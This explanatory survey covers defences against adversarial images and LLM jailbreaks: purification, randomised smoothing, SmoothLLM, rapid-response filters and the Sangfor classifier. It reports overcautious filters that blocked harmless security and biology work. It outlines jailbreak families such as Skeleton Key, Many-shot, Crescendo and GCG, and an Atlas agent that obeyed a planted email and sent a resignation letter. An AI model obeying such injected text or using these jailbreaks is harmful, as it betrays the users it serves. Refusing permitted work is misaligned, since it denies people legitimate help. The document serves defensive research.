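The first cleaners were ordinary image-processing tools. Adversarial changes are small and finely arranged, so discarding fine detail might disturb them. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five tools on ImageNet photographs altered to fool a ResNet-50 classifier. Three were compressing the photographs as JPEGs, reducing each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops. The other two rebuild the picture. Total variation minimisation keeps about half the pixels, chosen at random, and fills in the simplest picture that fits them. Image quilting assembles the picture from a database of a million small patches of clean photographs.

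Without a transformation, most of the attacks succeeded nearly every time. The classifier correctly labelled 40 to 60% of the attacked photographs after cropping and 30 to 40% after either rebuilding method, compared with 76% of unaltered photographs. Retraining the network on transformed photographs raised the scores further, but lost the main advantage of cleaning, which is that the model stays unchanged.

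In these tests the attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know about the transformation. Rounding to 3 bits shows how much the attacker's ignorance helps the defender. It leaves 8 brightness levels, each covering 32 of the original 256 steps. If an attacker raises a pixel value by 8 steps, the rounding removes the change about three quarters of the time. Otherwise the value crosses into the next level, and the change grows from 8 steps to 32. An attacker who knows about the rounding can alter only the pixels near a boundary, with four times the effect.

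Guo and colleagues hoped that attackers would be unable to compute useful gradients through such transformations, several of which involve random choices. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore lists them as ways of obscuring the gradient. But attackers can replace the transformation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient (BPDA), and they can average the gradient over many random runs (expectation over transformation, or EOT). The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) concluded that these transformations do not withstand adaptive attacks.

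### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing also relies on randomness, but it comes with a proof. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. If f is the original classifier and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

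Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how far an attacker can move x before the winning class can change. They measure the move by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A move of length 1 could change one value from 0 to 1, or a thousand values by about 8/255 each.

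Suppose the original classifier gives the right label to a noisy copy of x with probability p, which is more than one half. The attacker changes the picture by δ, which shifts every noisy copy by δ. The owner doesn't know which noisy copies the classifier gets wrong, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which they all lie on the side the attacker is moving towards, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

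In that direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a share p of the copies to fall on the right side, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ is the normal distribution function, and its inverse Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of the curve below it. After the attacker's move, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of δ, and the share of right answers is

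Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The right label keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, so no change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. This holds for any classifier, however large or irregular, because the proof uses nothing about it except p.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.32. The radius rises to 0.58 if p is 0.99 and falls to 0.06 if p is 0.6. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

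### How many model calls the vote takes

The program has to estimate p from a sample of copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to put a lower limit on p, accepting a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture.

Returning a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the program returned no label for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

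Small samples also limit the radius. If all 100 copies get the same label, the owner can be 99.9% sure only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375 at σ = 0.25. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is about 0.95 at the same σ.

The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within the radius R, but the label may still be wrong. If an attacker has changed the picture by more than R before the program receives it, the program may certify the attacker's label. An attacker can also push the vote close to a tie, so that the program declines to answer. For a vehicle approaching a stop sign, that could be almost as bad as a wrong answer.

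The radius is also small compared with the changes that the attacks on the traffic-sign classifier could make. A change of length 0.32 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture alters each value by about a fifth of one 8-bit step, whereas those attacks could alter every value by eight steps. A sticker covering a tenth of the picture would usually be far outside the radius too.

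### A denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

The theorem applies to any classifier, but an ordinary one does so badly on noisy pictures that p is too low to certify much. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy pictures, which meant retraining it. Salman and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and put a denoiser in front of it. The program adds noise to each copy, the denoiser removes as much as it can, and the classifier labels the result. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also points out that the guarantee still holds, because the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f in the theorem.

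This means the cleaner only has to remove noise that the owner added and whose distribution the owner knows, instead of finding and removing the attacker's change, which could take any form.

Salman and colleagues first trained their denoisers to recover clean pictures from noisy ones, then trained them further so that the classifier would give each denoised picture the same label as the clean original. Neither stage needs human labels. When they could not compute gradients through the classifier, they used publicly available classifiers instead, which worked nearly as well on ImageNet. The second stage left strange marks in the denoised pictures but raised the certified accuracy, the share of pictures that get the right label with at least a given certified radius.

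The table shows results on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. The last row comes from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

| System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no denoiser | 12% | 4% |
| ResNet-50, denoiser trained with stand-ins | 56% | 31% |
| ResNet-50, denoiser trained with the classifier itself | 60% | 33% |
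| ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures | 70% | 52% |
| BEiT classifier with a public diffusion model | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The clean accuracy in the table is the vote's accuracy. Even with the better denoiser, ResNet-50 scored about 16 points below its usual 76%, so the guarantee means more wrong answers for ordinary users.

Salman and colleagues also used their denoisers to clean images before sending them to four commercial image services, run by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the underlying models. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the denoisers gave higher certified accuracy than adding noise alone. The researchers used only 100 noisy copies of each picture because of the cost. At that number, a customer who pays per call would pay 100 times as much per picture.

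Carlini and colleagues needed no training at all. They used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures at many different noise levels. During training it sees pictures of the form

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α falls as the noise increases. Scaling a smoothed copy by √α puts it in this form if σ² = (1 − α)/α, so the owner can look up the noise level that matches σ and run the denoiser once. Generating a picture from pure noise takes many such passes, but here a single pass gave the classifier better pictures. Carlini and colleagues suspect that further passes lose information about the original, because each one adds some new noise.

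Part of Carlini and colleagues' improvement comes from the classifier, since BEiT alone gets 88.6% of ImageNet pictures right. Their advantage also disappears for larger attacks. At a radius of 3, they certified 13.1% of pictures, about seven points fewer than the best specially trained system. Both models are also large, and they report a latency of 1.5 seconds per picture on an A100 data-centre processor, with 32 pictures processed at a time. They used 10,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, which would take about four hours at 1.5 seconds per copy, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds covers all 32.

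The delivery firm could use this method without new data only if a public diffusion model works well on its camera pictures. The diffusion models in these tests were trained on the same kind of pictures as the classifiers. If no such model exists for road scenes, the firm would probably need far more than a few hundred photographs to train one.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, gives up the vote and the guarantee and uses the diffusion model to remove the attack itself. It first adds noise to the incoming picture x′:

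x(t) = √α(t) · x′ + √(1 − α(t)) · noise

The diffusion model then works backwards from x(t) in small steps, removing some noise at each step and adding a little fresh noise, until it produces a clean picture for the classifier.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked pictures steadily closer to that of clean ones. Enough noise therefore hides the attacker's change, but it also destroys the picture's content. If the noise hides the digits on a speed-limit sign, the diffusion model will draw plausible digits, which may be wrong. The owner has to choose a noise level t high enough to hide the attack but low enough to preserve the content. On a scale where 1 is almost pure noise, Nie and colleagues used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet, which correspond to 100 and 150 denoising steps.

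On CIFAR-10, an ordinary wide residual network with DiffPure in front of it had an accuracy of 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same type, without extra data, scored 65.24% under the same attack. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure scored 67.79% on clean images and 40.93% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255.

DiffPure's results were more striking against unfamiliar attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained on per-pixel attacks scored 49.0% against them, but only 4.8% against StAdv, which warps the picture instead of changing its pixel values directly. An ordinary network with DiffPure scored 70.0% against the per-pixel attacks and 55.0% against StAdv. This supports the claim that cleaning can work without advance knowledge of the attack, although Nie and colleagues say that DiffPure cannot handle changes to a picture's colours.

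Much of DiffPure's protection came from the fresh noise added during the backward steps. Removing that noise raised accuracy on clean pictures slightly but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.64% to 39.86%. But an attacker with enough runs can average over random noise, and DiffPure scored well below its original figures in later tests with stronger attacks.

DiffPure is also slow. Classifying one ImageNet picture on a V100, an older data-centre processor, took 0.062 seconds without it and 17.14 seconds with it. Nie and colleagues rule out real-time use.

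### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods change the picture directly until it scores as more natural under a generative model. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides patches of a picture and fills them in from the visible ones. An adversarial change too small to see can make this model draw on the wrong patches and fill the gaps badly. The purifier therefore runs PGD in reverse, changing each pixel in small steps to reduce the filling-in error. A second version fine-tunes the purifier to help the classifier get the right answer.

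Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, start from the choice of noise level. A denoiser working at high noise removes more of the attack but loses detail, while one working at low noise keeps the detail and some of the attack. TARO runs the same denoiser at both levels and moves the picture towards

u_high + γ( u_low − u_high )

where u_high and u_low are the two denoised pictures. With γ = 1 the target is simply the low-noise result. Wesego and Rooshenas had their best results against per-pixel attacks with γ = 1.5, which exaggerates the detail that high noise removes.

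The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, all with a 28-layer wide residual network as the classifier. The attacks compute gradients through both the purifier and the classifier, and in the 2026 tests they also average over the purifier's randomness.

| Purifier | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (2022) | AutoAttack | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| AMRM-Pure | 200-step PGD | 92.03% | 50.57% |
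| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 200-step PGD | 93.11% | 62.13% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | AutoAttack | 93.11% | 75.83% |
| TARO, two noise levels | 20-step PGD, approximate gradient | 93.41% | 88.27% |
| TARO, two noise levels | AutoAttack, full gradient | 90.62% | 71.09% |

The scores depend at least as much on the attack as on the purifier. Dou and colleagues consider AutoAttack too weak for purifiers that use diffusion, and their own method scores nearly 14 points lower under PGD than under AutoAttack. TARO loses 17 points when the attacker follows the gradient through every step of the purifier, but that test used only 128 pictures, so the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower. In the most demanding tests in the table, the two methods score about 62% and 71%, below the roughly 74% that the best adversarially trained network reaches under AutoAttack. Both are more accurate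 on clean pictures than most such networks.

TARO's results also weaken the claim that purifiers work against any attack. Against attacks with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, its basic version scored only 69.21%, compared with 82.11% for DiffPure. Adding a term that makes the two denoised pictures agree raised TARO's score to 88.99%. Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge that the owner has to choose the settings for each threat model, so the owner must still guess what the attacker will do.

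*NAPPure* (2025) handles a wider range of attacks, including blurring, distortion and a patch in the middle of the picture. In tests on 512 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50 classifier, it outperformed DiffPure by 8.19%. A purifier that handles patches would suit the delivery firm better than one designed only for faint changes, because stickers are easier to put on a real sign than faint changes are.

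Purification still takes seconds. *NADD* (2026), another diffusion purifier, takes time in proportion to the number of steps. On ImageNet, 10 steps take 1.2 seconds, 50 take 5.8 and 200 take 24.7. Dou and colleagues report 62.52 seconds for their fine-tuned purifier on ImageNet and 81.54 for DiffPure, using batches of 32 pictures on an A40 processor. If those times are for a whole batch, the fine-tuned purifier needs about two seconds per picture. TARO needs ten denoiser passes for a five-step run with two noise levels. Wesego and Rooshenas used 20 random samples in the defence, which would make 200 passes per picture.

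### Altering and rewording prompts

*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies smoothing to text by changing some of the characters instead of adding Gaussian noise. It defends against jailbreaks, in particular those made by GCG, a search method that finds a string of apparently meaningless characters to add to a harmful request. Inserting random characters into this string, equal to 10% of its length, or replacing a continuous stretch of that length, reduced the attack success rate to below 1%.

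The defence randomly alters several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each and goes by the majority of the answers. Assuming the copies are independent, a jailbreak that works on 20% of altered copies succeeds on a majority of five about 6% of the time and a majority of nine about 2%. One that works on 80% of copies succeeds on a majority of five 94% of the time. Voting therefore helps against jailbreak strings that stop working after small changes, but it can slightly raise the success rate of jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences, which remain readable despite a few typing errors.

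*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM also reduced the success of two other attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, to nearly zero. The company with the customer assistant could use SmoothLLM on a rented model, since the method only requires sending prompts and reading answers. But with nine copies, each customer's question takes nine model calls.

The defence also damages ordinary requests. The test of fragility altered only the attacker's string, but in deployment the attack's position in the prompt is unknown, so the defence has to alter the whole prompt. If it replaces each character with a probability of 10%, about four in ten five-letter words will contain an error. A language model can usually infer the intended word, but it can't recover a replaced digit in an order number, and a ten-digit number would be unchanged in only about a third of the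 copies.

Paraphrasing avoids some of this damage. A language model first rewords the prompt, and the assistant answers the reworded version. Rewording aims to preserve meaning, so a meaningless string is likely to disappear. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combines rewording with voting and trains a small network to choose among several kinds of rewording. In tests on three language models and three jailbreaks, this method balanced resisting attacks and following ordinary instructions better than the other defences compared. Each reworded copy can need two model calls, one to write it and one to answer it.

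Rewording still causes problems when the exact words matter. If a customer asks the assistant to check the spelling of a letter, the paraphraser may correct the mistakes before the letter reaches the assistant. It may also change code, quotations and product names. A faithful paraphrase also preserves a jailbreak that works through its meaning, such as a story in which a character explains how to do something dangerous. The company would need a filter to block such requests.

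## Filtering new attacks as they appear

A company that runs a chat model usually filters out jailbreaks with a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The classifier adds some computation to every request, but because it is separate from the chat model, the company can retrain it often without changing that model, even if the company only rents the chat model.

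Supporters of this approach expect every defence to fail eventually. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues point out that people have publicly broken some of the strongest language-model defences within hours of their release, and that a decade of work on image classifiers made little progress against new attacks. They propose accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed, watching for them, and blocking each new class after seeing its first few examples.

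More recent tests give this view some support. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some defences have become much harder to break, however. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on one of its defences without finding a universal jailbreak, although they found narrower ones. CNAS still considers every model breakable in principle, because a classifier learns only an approximate boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and attackers can look for the places where it is wrong.

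### How quickly a filter goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a filter's performance changes over time. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated between February and December 2023, and trained a classifier on the first month's data. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later, because users had moved on to newer jailbreaks.

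The researchers then retrained the classifier every week on its own labels. The current version labeled each new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were all correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks, while the retrained one missed 0.3%. Having people label every prompt did not improve the result, so the owner would need human labels only for the first month.

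Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each new one resembled the old ones closely enough for the classifier to recognise it and learn what was different about it. The classifier would probably label an entirely new kind of jailbreak "harmless", and retraining on that label would then teach it to let such jailbreaks through.

The slow change may be partly due to how Piet and colleagues built their data. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic based on only 76 originals from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The same few jailbreaks therefore recur for months with different harmful requests attached. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not know about the classifier or try to get around it.

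For new kinds of jailbreak, Piet and colleagues propose a second test that does not depend on what the prompt looks like. When the chat model gives a harmful answer, another model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The system then combines that text with ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, and sends them to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the text as a working jailbreak. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this test missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, while the retrained classifier missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. But the test caught some unfamiliar jailbreaks that the classifier had missed, so it may be more useful for alerting human analysts than for blocking prompts.

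### Turning one example into a thousand

A company that has just discovered a jailbreak may have only one example of it to train a classifier on. Peng and colleagues therefore use a language model to write more examples, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. The model summarises the strategy behind the observed jailbreak, then applies it to a different harmful request. They made 1,000 such attempts for each family of jailbreaks.

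Some of the attempts went wrong. One variant was meant to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency. A classifier trained on many such failures could learn to block harmless requests, so a careful owner would check at least a sample of the variants.

Peng and colleagues built a test called RapidResponseBench to compare ways of using these variants. It contains six families of jailbreaks, each in an original and an altered version. The altered version represents what attackers might try once the original stops working.

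| Family | Original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model keeps rewording the request | Some words also translated or misspelt |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to be completed | Hides it in a paragraph to be completed |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to attach warnings to harmful answers instead of refusing | Also asks for a particular opening to the answer |
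| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation towards the request over several turns | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a simple code | Uses Morse code |

The researchers applied each attack family to three separate sets of 100 harmful requests: one to produce training examples, one to test the original version and one to test the altered version. They attacked three chat models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-2, checked the prompts sent to each model but not the answers. Llama-Guard-2 is itself a language model, so attackers can try to jailbreak it too. Ordinary many-shot prompts never got past it, but they did once the researchers added text addressed to the classifier.

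### Five ways to use the examples

In the first of the five methods, a language model writes a search pattern for each jailbreak and each variant. It has up to five tries to make each pattern match the jailbreak without matching any of a set of harmless prompts. The system then blocks every prompt that matches a pattern.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the filter by training a small LoRA adapter for Llama-Guard-2 on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and variants and as many harmless prompts. After one pass through these examples, they adjusted the filter's threshold so that the whole system refused as often as it had before.

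An embedding classifier is simpler. A small model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and the classifier uses a weighted total of those numbers to decide whether to block the prompt. The classifier needs very little training, but it depends on the small model producing sufficiently different numbers for jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

Retrieving examples leaves the filter's weights unchanged. For each incoming prompt, the system finds the five most similar jailbreaks in its collection and passes them to Llama-Guard-2 with the prompt.

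The fifth method adds a defensive suffix to any prompt that resembles a known jailbreak, rather than blocking the prompt. The suffix is a short reminder of the chat model's principles. A language model writes one for each known jailbreak and revises it until the chat model refuses that jailbreak but still answers a harmless request.

With one observed example from each family, the fine-tuned filter reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the original jailbreaks and 93.6% on the altered ones, the best of the five methods on both. Written patterns reduced attack success on the originals more than fifteenfold but generalised badly to the altered versions, because attackers can easily avoid a pattern by changing the wording. The embedding classifier also generalised badly. Retrieved examples generalised better, and the defensive suffix sometimes worked better on altered jailbreaks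 than on the originals.

The difference between 99.6% and 93.6% is larger than it looks. If half of all attempts succeeded before the repair, the success rate would fall to 0.2% for the original jailbreaks and 3.2% for the altered ones. An attacker who made twenty independent attempts would then have about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once with the originals and 48% with the altered versions.

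Most of the fine-tuned filter's advantage came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues trained it only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, 12% of attacks succeeded across both versions, compared with 1.3% with 1,000 variants per family. The variants also roughly halved attack success rates against the written patterns and the embedding classifier, but hardly affected the defensive suffix. Using a more capable model to write the variants mattered less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest reduced the attack success rate against the fine-tuned filter by about 40% and improved the other methods little.

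All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, but the fine-tuned filter caused the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues think this is partly because they trained the filter on harmless prompts from the same collection they used for testing. The company with the customer assistant could get the same benefit by training its filter on customers' questions from its logs.

### Finding the first success

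A company must notice a new jailbreak before it can respond, and Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, though not in time to stop it. This is plausible for many services, because users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it, and a thorough review may need an expensive model or a person. In their tests, they used a language model with 70 billion weights to classify answers as harmful or not, and treated its classifications as correct. A company with a less reliable reviewer would find some jailbreaks late and miss others.

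Companies can also pay outside researchers to report jailbreaks. This works best if well-meaning people find most jailbreaks before attackers do and use strategies similar to the attackers'.

Even fast detection comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm, and Peng and colleagues think rapid response may then be inadequate on its own. Rapid response suits misuse that needs a long series of answers, because the company has time to interrupt it. It may also help if attackers try a new jailbreak on minor requests, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for something dangerous. The customer assistant is a fairly good candidate for rapid response, since most of what an attacker could get from it would embarrass the company without endangering anyone.

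### A filter that updates in production

Since April 2026, Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has updated its commercial safety classifier mainly through a rapid-response system. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped build the system at the company, describe it in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. It handles new jailbreaks as well as plain requests on new subjects, such as help with gambling, that the classifier has never learned to block.

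An update starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Three language models then write about 4,000 more, half harmful and half harmless. For a new subject, the harmless examples deliberately resemble harmful ones. For example, a request for gambling tips is paired with a request for material to discourage gambling. Without such pairs, the classifier could learn to block every mention of the subject.

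Next, the system runs the current classifier on each example eight times. It keeps every example that gets a wrong or uncertain result in any run, along with some of the easy ones. It then trains a new classifier from the original base model, using the examples kept from this update and all earlier ones. The company can discard a bad update completely, because the next version doesn't build on its weights.

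The current classifier tends to either miss harmful prompts or block harmless ones, depending on the threat. Before the updates, it caught only 42.58% of harmful gambling requests, and it blocked 66.87% of harmless role-play prompts. After the relevant updates, it caught 98.88% of harmful gambling requests and 97.70% of harmful role-play prompts, while blocking less than 2% of the harmless prompts in each group.

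A new version of the classifier goes into use only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than five points on any earlier one. F1 falls when the classifier misses attacks or blocks harmless requests. A version that falls slightly short gets a second round of training, and people take over if the system fails twice.

Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, for which the language models wrote poor examples. The paper gives detailed results for only six of the threats. The system learns only from single requests and single exchanges, so it couldn't learn to stop a jailbreak that develops over several turns, like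 Crescendo.

At Sangfor's pace, a company that confirmed a new jailbreak on Saturday morning could have a new filter by Sunday. But the customer assistant's logs hold only a handful of examples, so the company's staff would first have to write or find more.

### The Claude Fable 5 repair

In June 2026, a bypassed filter led to a model's worldwide withdrawal. Anthropic had released two versions of its most capable model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, including safety classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

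When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier's boundary should then reach only low-risk material. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. People who worked in security were affected more than that average suggests. SC Media quoted an IBM researcher who complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post with any connection to cybersecurity, and another expert who had triggered the safeguards by asking for secure code.

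Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

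Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By Anthropic's account, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards considered them very strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

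Anthropic gives no figure for that increase, or for how often the classifier blocks altered versions of the technique. For some methods in Peng and colleagues' tests, success against the original jailbreak did not reliably predict success against altered versions, so a buyer would want to know more than the 99% figure. The nineteen days without Fable 5 are a poor measure of how long the repair took, because they include negotiations with the government and a review of the evidence.

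Anthropic later retrained another classifier to block less. At launch, Fable 5 had refused almost all questions about biology. The company had chosen to release the model for other uses and accept many false positives in biology rather than spend weeks or months refining the classifier first. On 7 August it announced a more precise version in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and produced new training data from the revised rules. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

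Users could get answers to many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Fable 5 still refused professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught such requests, but it does not report how many the old and new versions missed. The 85% therefore measures the benefit to users but not any loss of protection. Fable 5.2, which replaced Fable 5's line in November, still has strong safeguards in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

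### Deciding how urgently to respond

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 bypass was, and they had no agreed scale for measuring it. Anthropic tested several of its own older models and some from competitors, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. It concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to its new model. While Fable 5 was still unavailable, CNAS reported that officials had acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model, and that they considered the source of the report highly credible.

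Anthropic has since published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that pose no added risk, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to find its level:

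- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find out about it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no quick fix exists, for example, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

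Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have given attackers something no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, since every security scanner can find the flaw. The score depends on what other tools can do as well as on the model's behaviour, so a company would need to reassess old findings as those tools improve.

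By this rule, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would probably score at or near the bottom of the scale, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Outsiders might reasonably be wary of a company grading the jailbreaks of its own product. CNAS would give the grading to two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. CNAS's four criteria are similar, but they also include whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or throughout a long task the model carries out by itself.

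For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. The company with the customer assistant could apply the same criteria less formally. Its Friday-evening jailbreak is easy to find and use, but if it produces only rude replies or information anyone can look up, staff don't need to work overnight to fix it. If the jailbreak lets users read other customers' orders, the company should switch the assistant off until the filter is ready.

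### Repairing the Atlas browser agent

OpenAI has applied rapid response to prompt injection, but it tries to find the attacks itself before anyone else uses them. Its ChatGPT Atlas browser has an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported in October that users had already shared successful prompt injections against Atlas, and that OpenAI's security chief said the company was building systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

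OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes the resulting system. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for success. The attacking model can test an attack in a simulator and revise it based on the agent's simulated response before committing to it. It also has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users, so it has an advantage over outside attackers.

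In one of the attacks it found, a planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email during the task and sent the resignation letter.

OpenAI used the successful attacks to retrain the agent, much as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini, and sent the new version to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the agent. The repair combines adversarial training with the rapid-response cycle. A filter alone might have worked poorly, because an instruction to send a letter is harmless when it comes from the user, so the classifier would have to identify who wrote the instruction as well as what it asks for.

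Searching for attacks in-house means OpenAI doesn't have to wait for a first victim, but it covers only the attacks that the attacking model can find. OpenAI therefore also plans to imitate attacks it observes in use and feed them into the same cycle. It doesn't report how often injections succeeded before and after the update, so its account shows that the cycle can produce a repair but not how much protection the repair gives. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access to them, and to read each confirmation request carefully.

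### Learning from what attackers send

The main objection to rapid response is that attackers write part of the training data. If a company retrains its filter on suspicious prompts, some people may send prompts to influence what the filter learns. *Rapid Poison*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows that attackers can corrupt a rapid-response filter so that it blocks harmless requests or lets jailbreaks through. Anthropic is among the companies that use rapid response in production, so the danger extends beyond laboratories.

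Systems that retrain without human checks seem most exposed to attackers who try to corrupt them. Piet and colleagues' classifier labels its own training data every week, and they argue that this did not corrupt it because jailbreaks changed slowly. But nobody in their data was trying to corrupt the classifier, so their argument does not apply to deliberate attempts.

Sangfor's system waits for a person to confirm each new threat. An automatic start would be faster, but Ming and colleagues keep the human check to make the system hard to poison. Testing each new classifier on earlier threats should also help, because it can reveal whether the classifier has become worse at catching them. So should training every version from the same base model, which lets the company remove a bad batch of examples and train again.

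These precautions have gaps. Staff confirm the threat and supply the first examples, but programs check the thousands of examples that language models generate from them. The release tests cover threats Sangfor already knows, so they could miss damage that affects only an unusual kind of request. Ming and colleagues do not report trying to poison their own system. A company that builds a similar one should test it this way before letting the system update a filter unattended.

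## When a few examples are enough

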